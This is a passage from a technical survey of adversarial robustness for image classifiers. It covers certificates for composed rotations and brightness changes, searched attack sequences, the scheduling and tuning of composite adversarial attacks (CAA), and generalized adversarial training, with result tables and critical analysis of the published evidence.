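2. Compute a bound $M$ on the L2 distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest sampled one. They measure distances at 200 finer angles within each gap and add a margin for the angles between those, using a proven limit (a Lipschitz constant) on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle.
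3. For each sampled angle, run the base classifier on up to 10,000 copies with random pixel noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a random brightness change of standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The correct label must win at every angle.
4. Calculate $R$ for each angle with the formula above and keep the smallest.
5. Accept the certificate if $R > \sqrt{M^2 + (\sigma^2/\sigma_b^2)\,b_0^2}$.

The right-hand side combines the distance to the nearest sampled rotation with the brightness change, rescaled to the same units, as in Pythagoras' theorem. With $R = 1.16$, $M = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma_b = 0.2$, a brightness limit of 0.1 gives 0.84, which is below $R$, so the proof succeeds, but a limit of 0.4 gives 1.28, which is above $R$, so it fails. Li and colleagues replace $M$ with $M + r$ to allow additional pixel noise with an L2 size of up to $r$.

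Blur, brightness, contrast and translation are easier, because their composition in a fixed order is still resolvable and needs no grid of samples.

Li and colleagues tested their certificates on 500 images from each dataset. The table also shows how accurate the smoothed classifier and an ordinary network were under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

| Changes, in order | Limits | Dataset | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
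|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, brightness | 10°, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Rotation, brightness | 30°, 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 68.2% | 9.0% |
| Rotation, brightness | 30°, 0.2 | ImageNet | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Rotation, brightness, L2 noise | 30°, 0.2, 0.05 | CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 0.4% |
| Rotation, brightness, L2 noise | 30°, 0.2, 0.05 | ImageNet | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
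| Brightness, contrast, translation, blur | 10%, 10%, 5 pixels, squared radius 1 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 67.6% | 5.6% |

These results were a large advance at the time. On CIFAR-10 images altered only by rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.6%, compared with at most 49.4% for Semantify-NN and 10.6% for DeepG.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Smoothing certificates depend on estimated vote shares, and Li and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of error. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) wanted certainty for systems that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, draws straight lines below and above each pixel's value as the angle changes, then moves the lines apart until they provably enclose every value. A separate verifier checks that no picture between the lines changes the network's answer.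 Super-DeepG works the same way as DeepG, but replaces DeepG's slow step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel.

DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per picture, and Super-DeepG took as little as 1.9. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The network in that test had no special training for rotations. Cohen and colleagues note that compositions fit the same mathematics but report no results for them.

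*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) certifies compositions of transformations for controllers that steer a simulated machine from camera images. One of the machines has two linked arms. In the image, the second arm rotates with its own joint and then shifts with the end of the first arm, so the mechanics fix the order of the transformations. The method bounds the pixels of each arm separately, combines the bounds into one image and calculates which positions the machine could reach next. The guarantee is about the machine's motion, so it cannot be compared directly with certified accuracy.

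Changes of camera angle are harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested networks on one camera movement at a time, from 0 to 5 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the certified share was 69% for roll, which rotates the picture, but only 10% for pitch and 7% for yaw. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it was 0% for all three. But the verifier ran out of time on 178 GTSRB checks, so the 0% results don't prove that successful attacks exist.

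Certified accuracy depends on the proof method as well as the classifier. Cohen and colleagues tested an older, faster method called FGV on the CIFAR-10 rotation task, and it certified at most 23% of pictures, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG on the same network.

### What a lower bound costs

Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound that holds against any future attack within the same limits. For rotations of up to 30 degrees followed by brightness changes of up to 0.2, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier of Li and colleagues has a robust accuracy between 61.4% and 68.2% on their test images, barring a small chance of error in the certificates.

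Obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the classifier has to work on noisy copies. An ordinary ImageNet network got 74.4% of the test pictures right, while the smoothed one that Li and colleagues used for rotations got 46.2%, with 30.4% certified. Halving the noise raised clean accuracy to 55.6% but cut the certified share to 9.8%, and doubling it lowered both. Certification is also slow, usually taking up to 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

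For some components, the ranges are also narrower than those in the compositional objective. Li and colleagues allowed the same brightness changes as Hsiung and colleagues, and larger rotations. But they did not certify hue or saturation, and they limited pixel noise to an L2 distance of 0.05. L-infinity noise of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by 1.74 in L2 distance, about 35 times that limit. They also left out clipping, so their certificates do not directly cover pictures in which a brightness change has turned the highlights pure white.

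Each certificate also covers only one attack order. The order matters little for rotation and brightness, because the interpolation weights for each pixel add up to 1. A uniform brightness change therefore has the same effect before or after the rotation, except in the black border that the rotation leaves. Contrast, blur and noise do not all commute, so a full guarantee would need either a proof for each order or one set of bounds wide enough to cover every order.

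Adding transformations quickly increases the computation needed for certification. Rotation and scaling both involve interpolation, so certifying them together would require a grid over both. With 556 settings for each, the grid would require more than 309,000 sampled pictures instead of 556. Li and colleagues considered it possible in theory to certify all six of their transformations together, but concentrated on shorter combinations, partly because pictures with more than two changes can become hard even for people to recognise.

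## Experiments on finding the strongest sequence

No proof yet covers all six components in every order, so most evidence about composed attacks comes from searching for sequences that make a classifier fail. Two studies from 2019 supplied early components for such sequences. Engstrom and colleagues described spatial changes, such as rotations, with a few adjustable numbers. Laidlaw and Feizi built ReColorAdv, which recolours every pixel and, according to Hsiung and colleagues, also includes norm-bounded noise.

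In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Mao, Chen and colleagues combined the spatial attack with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step on the pixels. Their classifier got 90% of pictures right before any attack. The more effective attack alone reduced accuracy to 65%, and choosing the more effective one for each picture reduced it to 56%. Applying the spatial attack and then FGSM to the result reduced it to 30%.

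### Searched attack sequences

Mao and colleagues then used a program to choose the sequence. Their method shares the name "composite adversarial attack" with the later CAA but solves a mostly different problem.

The program chooses from 32 operations: six algorithms that search for L-infinity noise, six for L2 noise, 19 for unrestricted changes such as fog, blur and rotation, and one operation that does nothing. A sequence uses algorithms from only one of the three groups, and each algorithm starts from the picture the previous one produced. For each place in the sequence, the program chooses an operation, one of eight limits and one of eight step counts. Either noise group gives seven operations to choose from, including the one that does nothing, so a sequence with three places has $(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3$, or about 90 million, possibilities.

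A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II searches the possible sequences. It starts with random sequences and scores each on how many pictures it breaks and how many gradient computations it needs. It then creates new sequences by exchanging parts between existing ones and changing parts at random, and repeats the process with the better ones. Mao and colleagues ran this search on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and tested the winning sequence on the 10,000 test pictures. They counted a picture as broken if the full sequence or any shortened version of it succeeded.

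These are the results for a classifier trained with L-infinity noise of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 50.12% | 900 |
| Best ensemble | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Best sequence | 49.18% | 800 |

Joining the algorithms in sequence gained 0.4 points over an ensemble that used the same amount of computation, and matched AutoAttack with a sixth of the computation. The 800 computations don't include the genetic search, which took three GPU-days, so the saving depends on reusing the sequence. On six other CIFAR-10 classifiers, the same sequence came within 0.2 points of what a new search achieved. The gain over AutoAttack was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% to 38.3% for one classifier and from 21.5% to 19.4% for another, though this test used only 1,000 images.

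The search needs some guidance because most sequences are weak. The best of 100 random sequences left the CIFAR-10 classifier with 52.1% accuracy, which made it a weaker attack than the best single algorithm.

For L-infinity and L2 noise, a longer sequence does not let the attacker change the picture more than a single attack could. After each algorithm, a re-projection step pulls the total change back inside the overall limit. If the first algorithm raises a pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 and the second raises it by another 4, re-projection cuts the total increase back to 8. The winning L-infinity sequence ran one algorithm twice and then a second one with a different loss, each with the full 8/255. Without re-projection, the total could have reached 24/255. Every picture the sequence can produce is therefore also within the limit of a single PGD attack, and the sequence is just a better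 way to search for it. Its 49.18% measures robustness to pixel noise, as AutoAttack's figure does. In CAA, by contrast, each component keeps its own range, and no step pulls the final picture back towards the original.

The unrestricted group is an exception because it has no overall limit and the changes accumulate. One sequence the program found for a CIFAR-10 classifier applies fog twice and then adds noise of up to 16/255. Mao and colleagues also attacked the two leading entries in a public contest on telling birds from bicycles. These classifiers got 95% to 100% of the pictures right under each of four existing attacks alone, but 7.9% and 4.0% under sequences found by the search. Compositional robustness measures the same kind of failure, but its objective forbids repeating an attack, which these sequences could do. Two layers of fog may also hide part of the object.

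### How CAA tunes each component

In each round, CAA applies every component once, in the current order, and tunes each one's strength before moving on to the next. It then revises the order for the next round. The attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, or after five rounds.

The tuning method, Comp-PGD, applies the idea of PGD to one component at a time. The strength of component $k$ starts at a random value in its interval $[\alpha_k, \beta_k]$ and then follows

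$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\!\left(\delta_k^{t} + s_k \cdot \operatorname{sign}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k^{t}}\right), \qquad s_k = \frac{2.5\,(\beta_k-\alpha_k)}{2T}.$$

As in ordinary PGD, each step has a fixed size, here $s_k$, and goes in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the strength outside its interval, clipping brings it back. Hsiung and colleagues used $T = 10$ steps for testing, so the rotation interval, which is 20 degrees wide, gives steps of 2.5 degrees. If the search starts at 6 degrees and the loss keeps rising with the angle, the next values are 8.5 and 11, and clipping reduces 11 to 10. The same formula gives steps of 0.05 for brightness and 2/255 for noise, where every pixel value has its own $\delta$.

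After ten steps, CAA fixes that component's strength and passes the altered image to the next component. With six components, a round takes up to 60 steps and the whole attack up to 300, plus the computation needed to revise the order.

Tuning one component at a time can miss harmful combinations. Suppose brightening a picture or raising its contrast alone makes it slightly easier to classify, but doing both turns the object white. A search that starts near the neutral strengths will lower the brightness first, because that raises the loss, and will never reach the harmful combination. Restarting the search from other strengths makes such misses less likely.

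The fixed steps are also coarse for hue. The hue interval covers the whole colour circle, so each step is 45 degrees, and a narrow band of harmful hues can fall between two steps.

Stopping at the first wrong answer makes the attack stronger and reduces the compute it needs. When Hsiung and colleagues turned early stopping off, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 2%, apparently because later steps sometimes undo an earlier success.

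### How CAA learns the order

CAA can't follow a gradient from one order to another, because an order, unlike a strength, can't change by a small amount. For example, rotation comes either before the noise or after it. CAA therefore replaces the order with a scheduling matrix $Z$, whose entries can vary smoothly. Each row is a position in the sequence, each column is a component, and $z_{ij}$ is the weight of component $j$ at position $i$. Each row and each column sums to 1. An ordinary order is the special case with a single 1 in each row and column.

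The picture that the attack has just produced contains only one component at each position, so it gives no information about the alternatives. CAA gets around this with a surrogate image, which mixes all the components at every position:

$$x^{i}_{\text{surr}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, A_j\!\left(x^{i-1}_{\text{surr}};\,\delta_j\right), \qquad x^0_{\text{surr}} = x.$$

If the first row of $Z$ gives hue a weight of 0.5, rotation 0.3 and noise 0.2, the first mixture overlays the recoloured picture at 50%, the rotated one at 30% and the noisy one at 20%. CAA then applies the components to this mixture and combines the results using the weights in the second row, and so on. The loss on the final mixture depends on every entry of $Z$, so its gradient indicates which components should have more weight at which positions.

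The surrogate approximates the actual attack, in which the classifier never receives a mixture. A weight that raises the loss on the mixture does not necessarily raise it on any real sequence.

The update is

$$Z^{t} = \mathcal{S}\!\left(\exp\!\left(Z^{t-1} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\right)\right).$$

The exponential acts on each entry separately and makes it positive. $\mathcal{S}$ is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. Sinkhorn's theorem guarantees convergence only for matrices whose entries are all positive, and *End-to-end permutation learning with Hungarian algorithm* gives examples of matrices with zeros for which the procedure oscillates forever.

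### A small matrix by hand

Take three components, hue, rotation and noise, in that column order. Suppose every entry of $Z$ starts at 1/3 and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.10 & 0 & 0\\ 0.69 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.69 & 1.39\end{pmatrix}.$$

More hue in the first two positions would raise the loss, as would more noise in the last. Adding 1/3 to each entry and taking exponentials gives

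$$1.40 \times \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1\\ 2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor 1.40 disappears at the first normalisation. Dividing each row by its sum gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.600 & 0.200 & 0.200\\ 0.500 & 0.250 & 0.250\\ 0.143 & 0.286 & 0.571\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows now add up to 1, but the columns add up to 1.243, 0.736 and 1.021. Dividing each column by its sum fixes the columns and shifts the row sums to 0.950, 0.987 and 1.063. The errors shrink with each repetition, and the matrix settles at

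$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.498 & 0.290 & 0.212\\ 0.398 & 0.347 & 0.255\\ 0.104 & 0.363 & 0.533\end{pmatrix}.$$

CAA now has to turn these weights back into an order, and the published descriptions give two different rules. In the text, Hsiung and colleagues name the Hungarian algorithm, which picks one entry from each row and column to maximize the total. Here it chooses the order hue, rotation, noise, with a total of 0.498 + 0.347 + 0.533 = 1.378. The next best order, rotation, hue, noise, totals 1.221.

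Their equation for this step, which also appears in the printed algorithm, instead takes the largest entry of each row. That gives hue, hue, noise, so the attack would use hue twice and never use rotation. Such a repeat can occur with three or more components, but with only two it requires a tie, because the second row is the first in reverse.

The difference affects which pictures the attack can produce. A second hue shift adds nothing, since the first can already reach any hue, but brightening a picture twice could raise its brightness by 0.4, twice the limit. Hsiung and colleagues name Hungarian assignment again in their conference slides, as do Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026) in the US patent on the method, *Composite adversarial attack model training for neural networks*. The documentation of *Composite-Adv*, the code published by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, lists fixed, random and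 scheduled orders as options but doesn't explain how the scheduled option resolves such a clash. The Hungarian algorithm is the right choice for reimplementing CAA. Its running time grows with $n^3$, according to the documentation of the matching library pygmtools, which is negligible for six components.

An earlier version of the attack, in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), multiplied each entry of the matrix $Z$ by the exponential of its gradient. If the gradient is zero, that rule leaves the matrix unchanged, while the later rule moves it back towards equal weights. In the example above, the later rule would reduce the entry 0.498 to about 0.39 in one round. The later version therefore gives more weight to the latest gradient and less to earlier rounds.

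### Scheduled against random order

Hsiung and colleagues compared learned orders with random ones on the same ResNet-50 classifiers. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Training | Dataset | Components | Random order | Scheduled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | all six | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | five semantic | 31.5% | 21.3% |
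| L-infinity | ImageNet | all six | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | five semantic | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | five semantic | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | five semantic | 31.2% | 20.6% |

Scheduling made the attack stronger in every case. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with different initialisations for the CIFAR-10 attack with all six components. Paired t-tests gave $p < 0.001$ for every classifier, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

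It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the learned matrix. In the printed algorithm, the random option also runs for several rounds and shuffles the order after each one, but Hsiung and colleagues state the five-round limit only for order scheduling. If the random attack had one round, the scheduled attack had up to five chances to break each image, and some of its advantage would come from the extra tries. Comparing five random orders with five scheduled ones, using the same number of gradient steps, would separate the effect of the matrix from that of the extra tries.

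### Noise before or after a semantic change

Two components can be applied in only two orders, so both are easy to test. Hsiung and colleagues tested both orders of noise and each semantic perturbation on the L-infinity-trained ImageNet classifier. The hue and contrast rows are the cases already discussed with the objective.

| Semantic component | ASR, semantic change first | ASR, noise first | Difference |
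|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% | 7.7 |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% | 3.3 |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% | 8.0 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% | 5.7 |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.4 |

The attack was stronger with noise last in all five pairs. A second classifier, trained against L-infinity attacks with a faster method, showed the same pattern, with differences of 2.6 to 7.4 points. For an ordinary classifier, the order made almost no difference because noise alone fooled it on every picture.

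Longer sequences can show the same effect on a single picture. In one example, an L-infinity-trained classifier recognised a warplane when the noise came first, followed by all five semantic changes. It failed when the attack applied hue, saturation and rotation first, then the noise, then brightness and contrast.

The search for noise was weak, so these differences don't measure the effect of order alone. According to the *Supplementary Material* of Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled the same ImageNet classifier on 53.6% of pictures with noise alone. Four of the five noise-first sequences had a lower ASR, as did saturation followed by noise. By the containment argument, the true ASR is at least 53.6% for every pair in either order. For the pair of noise and contrast, raising the noise-first figure to that minimum would cut the gap from 9.4 points to 4.6. A stronger search would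 probably raise the contrast-first figure too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Separate or joint tuning

Instead of tuning the components one after another, an attacker can fix the order and update all the strengths at once. Hsiung and colleagues call this Ensemble-PGD. It can in principle find combinations that Comp-PGD misses, such as the harmful mix of brightness and contrast described above. In their tests it did much worse. These are the attack success rates on the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50:

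| Components | Comp-PGD | Joint tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation, noise | 64.6% | 43.2% |
| Hue, rotation, noise | 78.4% | 54.7% |
| Brightness, contrast, noise | 78.0% | 57.9% |
| Five semantic, scheduled | 75.5% | 46.3% |
| All six, scheduled | 95.8% | 72.0% |

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that joint tuning is harder because it optimises more variables at once. Both methods search the same set of pictures, so the lower figures reflect failures of the joint search. A perfect joint search would fool a model at least as often as any one of its components. Yet PGD noise alone fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on every picture, while joint tuning of all six components, including noise, fooled it on only 91.5% with scheduled orders and 80.7% with random ones.

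Differences in computation may also matter, since Comp-PGD gives each component its own ten steps, or 60 for a full sequence, while ten joint steps would update everything only ten times. Hsiung and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal computation. The result supports Comp-PGD over this joint search, but a joint search with more steps or several starting points might beat it. Running Comp-PGD first and then tuning all the strengths together from the point it reaches would keep its successes and look for more nearby.

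### Grid search

The other obvious alternative is grid search, which tries every combination of a few set strengths. Hsiung and colleagues compared it with CAA, using the five semantic components in the same fixed order for both. CAA had a higher ASR at every grid size they tried and needed much less computation.

With $K$ values for each of $N$ components, grid search must try $K^N$ combinations, so ten values for each of five components give 100,000. CAA needs about $N \times T \times R$ gradient steps, where $R$ is the number of random starting points. With five components, ten steps and five starting points, that is 250. A gradient step takes more computation than a simple classification, but far less than 400 times as much.

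A grid can also miss harmful strengths that fall between its points, such as hues within the 36-degree gaps between ten evenly spaced values. Comp-PGD starts from random values, so its restarts can land in those gaps. But grid search can't get stuck near a poor starting point. The experiment included no noise component, because a grid over thousands of separate pixel changes would be impossible.

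### How far the search may be from the worst case

Like other scores from attacks, robust accuracy under CAA is only an upper bound, because the search may miss a harmful sequence. The bound can be very loose. Tsai and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 with 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same six components and limits both times. Robust accuracy was 16.1% under the 2021 version and 3.7% under the later one. It also fell with random orders, from 26.0% to 10.8%, so better scheduling can't be the only reason for the drop.

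A stronger search could do little to lower scores that are already close to zero. It matters more for classifiers that keep a substantial score, such as the ones Hsiung and colleagues trained on CAA examples, because their apparent gain in robustness could be partly due to the search failing to find stronger attack sequences.

The orders are the easiest part of the search to check. Hsiung and colleagues do not compare the learned orders with all 720, so it is unknown how often CAA misses an order that would have worked. Trying every order would be feasible on a sample of 1,000 test pictures. At 43,200 gradient steps per picture, it would take 43.2 million steps. That is about a seventh of the 315 million used to train one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers on composed examples, with 50,000 pictures, 150 passes through the data and 42 attack steps per picture. The check would still leave the strengths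 to a local search, but it would show how much the schedule overstates robustness by trying only five orders.

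## Experiments on training against composed attacks

The most direct defence against composed attacks is to train on them. Tsai and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as generalized adversarial training (GAT), and Hsiung and colleagues later tested it on a larger scale. GAT uses CAA to approximate the inner maximum of the compositional objective, so the classifier learns from images altered by all six attack components.

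### The training loop

GAT starts from a classifier that already resists L-infinity noise and repeats four steps for each batch of pictures:

1. Choose one attack order for the whole batch. GAT-f shuffles the components at random, and GAT-fs takes the order from CAA's scheduling matrix.
2. Apply the first component, using seven Comp-PGD steps to tune its strength for each picture.
3. Pass the altered picture to the next component, and continue until all six have acted, even if the classifier is already wrong.
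4. Update the weights on the finished pictures, with their original labels.

Training uses the same six ranges as the tests. Hsiung and colleagues turned off CAA's early stopping during training so that the classifier would learn from every component. Later components can undo an earlier success, so some training images are easier to classify than those the attack would find in testing with early stopping on.

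Training takes six times as many gradient steps per image as seven-step training on noise alone. Hsiung and colleagues kept the version with the best test accuracy, so the published figures may be slightly optimistic.

### The loss and the starting point

GAT works with either the Mądry loss or the TRADES loss, which includes a penalty for giving different outputs on the unaltered and composed pictures. Hsiung and colleagues compared them for GAT-f on CIFAR-10, using scheduled attacks:

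| Network | Loss | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Mądry | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| WideResNet-34 | Mądry | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 34.0% | 5.0% |

The ResNet-50 trained with TRADES scored 3.7% against all six components, the same as a ResNet-50 trained on noise alone. The gap between TRADES and the Mądry loss may depend on the weight of the TRADES penalty. These results led Hsiung and colleagues to choose the Mądry loss for their main models.

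They also found that training from random weights was unstable, which they attributed to the number of different perturbations. A new classifier has to learn the categories from images that are recoloured, rotated and noisy at once. The published evidence is a set of training curves for clean accuracy, in which classifiers that started from an L-infinity-robust model finished with higher accuracy than most of those that started from random weights.

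### Results on CIFAR-10

These are the robust accuracies of three ResNet-50 classifiers. The composed attacks use scheduled orders.

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | GAT-fs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Noise alone (AutoAttack) | 0.0% | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| Hue, saturation, noise | 0.0% | 30.8% | 43.5% |
| Hue, rotation, noise | 0.0% | 18.8% | 36.6% |
| Brightness, contrast, noise | 0.0% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
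| Five semantic | 44.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| All six | 0.0% | 3.7% | 21.8% |

Compared with L-infinity training, GAT-fs gained 45.3 points against the five semantic components and 18.1 against all six. It lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 7.3 points under AutoAttack.

About half of GAT-fs's semantic gain over the L-infinity-trained classifier makes up for a weakness that L-infinity training introduced. Under the five semantic components, the ordinary classifier kept 44.2% accuracy, more than twice as much as the L-infinity-trained one. GAT-fs scored 22.4 points higher than the ordinary classifier.

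GAT-fs helped much less against single semantic changes. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.6% under hue shifts and from 77.0% to 80.4% under brightness changes. Under saturation, rotation and contrast changes, GAT-fs was slightly less accurate than the L-infinity-trained classifier because its clean accuracy was lower.

The loss of noise robustness looks larger when compared with stronger L-infinity defences. Among the WideResNet-34 classifiers, one trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the weights during training, kept 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for GAT-fs. Under all six attack components, the AWP classifier kept 1.7% and GAT-fs kept 21.9%.

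### ImageNet and SVHN

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the attack components one at a time. The "lost" columns give the share of images still classified correctly that each new component caused the model to misclassify. The L-infinity figure for three components is calculated from the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | L-infinity training | Lost | GAT-f | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
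| None | 62.4% | | 60.0% | |
| Hue | 38.1% | 39% | 51.0% | 15% |
| + saturation | 33.9% | 11% | 48.2% | 5% |
| + rotation | 21.8% | 36% | 44.5% | 8% |
| + brightness | 14.4% | 34% | 42.2% | 5% |
| + contrast | 9.0% | 38% | 38.9% | 8% |
| + noise | 2.8% | 69% | 11.8% | 70% |

GAT-f lost far less accuracy than the L-infinity-trained classifier at each of the five semantic stages. Adding noise in the last stage then cut the remaining accuracy of both classifiers by about 70%. GAT-f was four times as accurate as the other classifier both before and after that stage, so its gain on ImageNet comes almost entirely from robustness to semantic attacks.

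The two classifiers reached that 70% differently. PGD noise alone fooled the L-infinity-trained classifier on 46% of the images it had classified correctly, and GAT-f on 58%. GAT-f is more vulnerable to noise alone, but adding noise to semantic changes causes fewer additional errors for it than for the L-infinity-trained classifier.

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the five semantic components removed 83% of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's remaining accuracy and 67% of GAT-fs's, so GAT helped somewhat against the noise there. On SVHN, the losses were 69% and 66%, respectively.

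Hsiung and colleagues compared GAT-fs on SVHN with a classifier trained on noise with TRADES. GAT-fs had 83.7% accuracy under the five semantic components, against 34.7% for the TRADES classifier, and 28.2% under all six components, against 10.6%. Its clean accuracy was higher too, at 93.6% against 90.3%, whereas GAT lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The recoloured and tilted digits may have acted as useful extra training data, but the two classifiers also used different losses, which could explain the gap instead.

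The PGD noise in CAA is weak, so CAA results on SVHN probably overstate the robustness of GAT more than that of TRADES. GAT-fs was slightly ahead of the TRADES classifier under PGD noise alone, but six points behind it under AutoAttack.

### Whether scheduling pays

GAT-fs takes longer than GAT-f because it also has to update the scheduling matrix. Hsiung and colleagues trained both versions on eight Nvidia V100 processors:

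| Network | Order in training | Hours | AutoAttack | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 16 | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Scheduled | 28 | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| WideResNet-34 | Random | 28 | 40.0% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | Scheduled | 55 | 42.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

Scheduling increased training time by 75% for the smaller network and 96% for the larger one. Accuracy under all six components rose by 3.0 and 1.8 points, respectively. Differences of this size could partly be due to chance variation between training runs, and only repeating the training would show whether they are.

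The gains under all six components are close to those under AutoAttack, while accuracy under the semantic components hardly changed. This suggests that scheduling mainly makes the noise in training harder to resist. Noise is usually strongest late in a sequence, so a schedule that maximises the loss would tend to put it there. If that explains the gains, a trainer could shuffle the five semantic components and always apply noise last, which takes no extra computation. Comparing that version with GAT-fs would show whether the matrix improves robustness enough to justify its computation.

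For ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders. Even so, training took about three days on 64 V100s, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The training commands in their published code also select random order.

### Random perturbations instead of a search

A cheaper alternative is to skip the search for harmful semantic changes. Hsiung and colleagues made one altered copy of the CIFAR-10 training set, with random semantic changes in random order, and then ran ordinary adversarial training on it, citing TRADES for the method. They tried three starting points with a WideResNet-34:

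| Training | Clean | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (TRADES) | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes, from scratch | 84.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Random changes, from an ordinary model | 88.1% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, from the TRADES model | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT-f | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that both Comp-PGD and order scheduling are essential. The experiment can't support the claim about scheduling, because GAT-f also used random orders and still performed much better.

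The evidence for Comp-PGD is stronger, but the comparison changes several things at once. GAT-f generates new composed images at every step, whereas the alternative reused one fixed set of semantic changes. The loss seems to differ too. With the TRADES loss, GAT-f on the same network scored 34.0% and 5.0%, below the 47.5% and 9.8% that random changes achieved starting from the TRADES model. So much of the difference credited to the search in the ablation may come from the choice of loss.

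When training started from the TRADES model, random changes alone produced about two thirds of GAT-f's gain against the five semantic components and just under half of its gain against all six. Someone with limited compute could try fresh random changes with the Mądry loss before using GAT.

### Robustness to "any combination"

All six attacks together fooled GAT-fs on 73.5% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, and GAT-f on 80.3% of the ImageNet images it had classified correctly. In absolute terms, these results don't support Hsiung and colleagues' claim that GAT can be robust to "any combination" of the attacks they tested.

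Some pairs of components contradict even the weaker reading of the claim, that GAT is more robust than the alternatives. On ImageNet, saturation followed by noise had an attack success rate (ASR) of 59.6% against GAT-f and 52.4% against the L-infinity-trained classifier. Contrast followed by noise had ASRs of 64.2% and 58.2%. Hsiung and colleagues tested ten ordered pairs of noise and one semantic component, and attacks succeeded more often against GAT-f in eight of them, although one was nearly a tie. The exceptions were the two pairs with hue. GAT-f was more robust in all the tests with three or more components, so its advantage depends on the attacker using several semantic changes or a hue shift.

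GAT-f depended less on the order of the attacks. Moving the noise from first to last raised its ASR by 0.1 to 6.7 points, compared with 3.3 to 9.4 points for the L-infinity-trained classifier.

CAA may also miss more failures in GAT classifiers than in the others. Tuning all the strengths jointly was much weaker than Comp-PGD against the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, but the two searches were about equally strong against GAT-fs on hue, saturation and noise, with ASRs of 47.3% and 47.0%. They may have succeeded on partly different images, in which case counting the failures found by either search would lower GAT-fs's score.

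All of these tests used the same components and ranges as training, so they measure how well GAT learned six known changes. They don't cover a blur, a warp or a larger rotation. Defences generally do badly on unfamiliar attacks. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a broad test in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack.

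### Why robustness to noise falls

The drop in accuracy under AutoAttack appears on all three datasets, and *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Small noise of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so a classifier with a smaller gradient is more robust to noise. A colour change can move the image only in certain directions, and a classifier resists it if $g$ is orthogonal to all of them.

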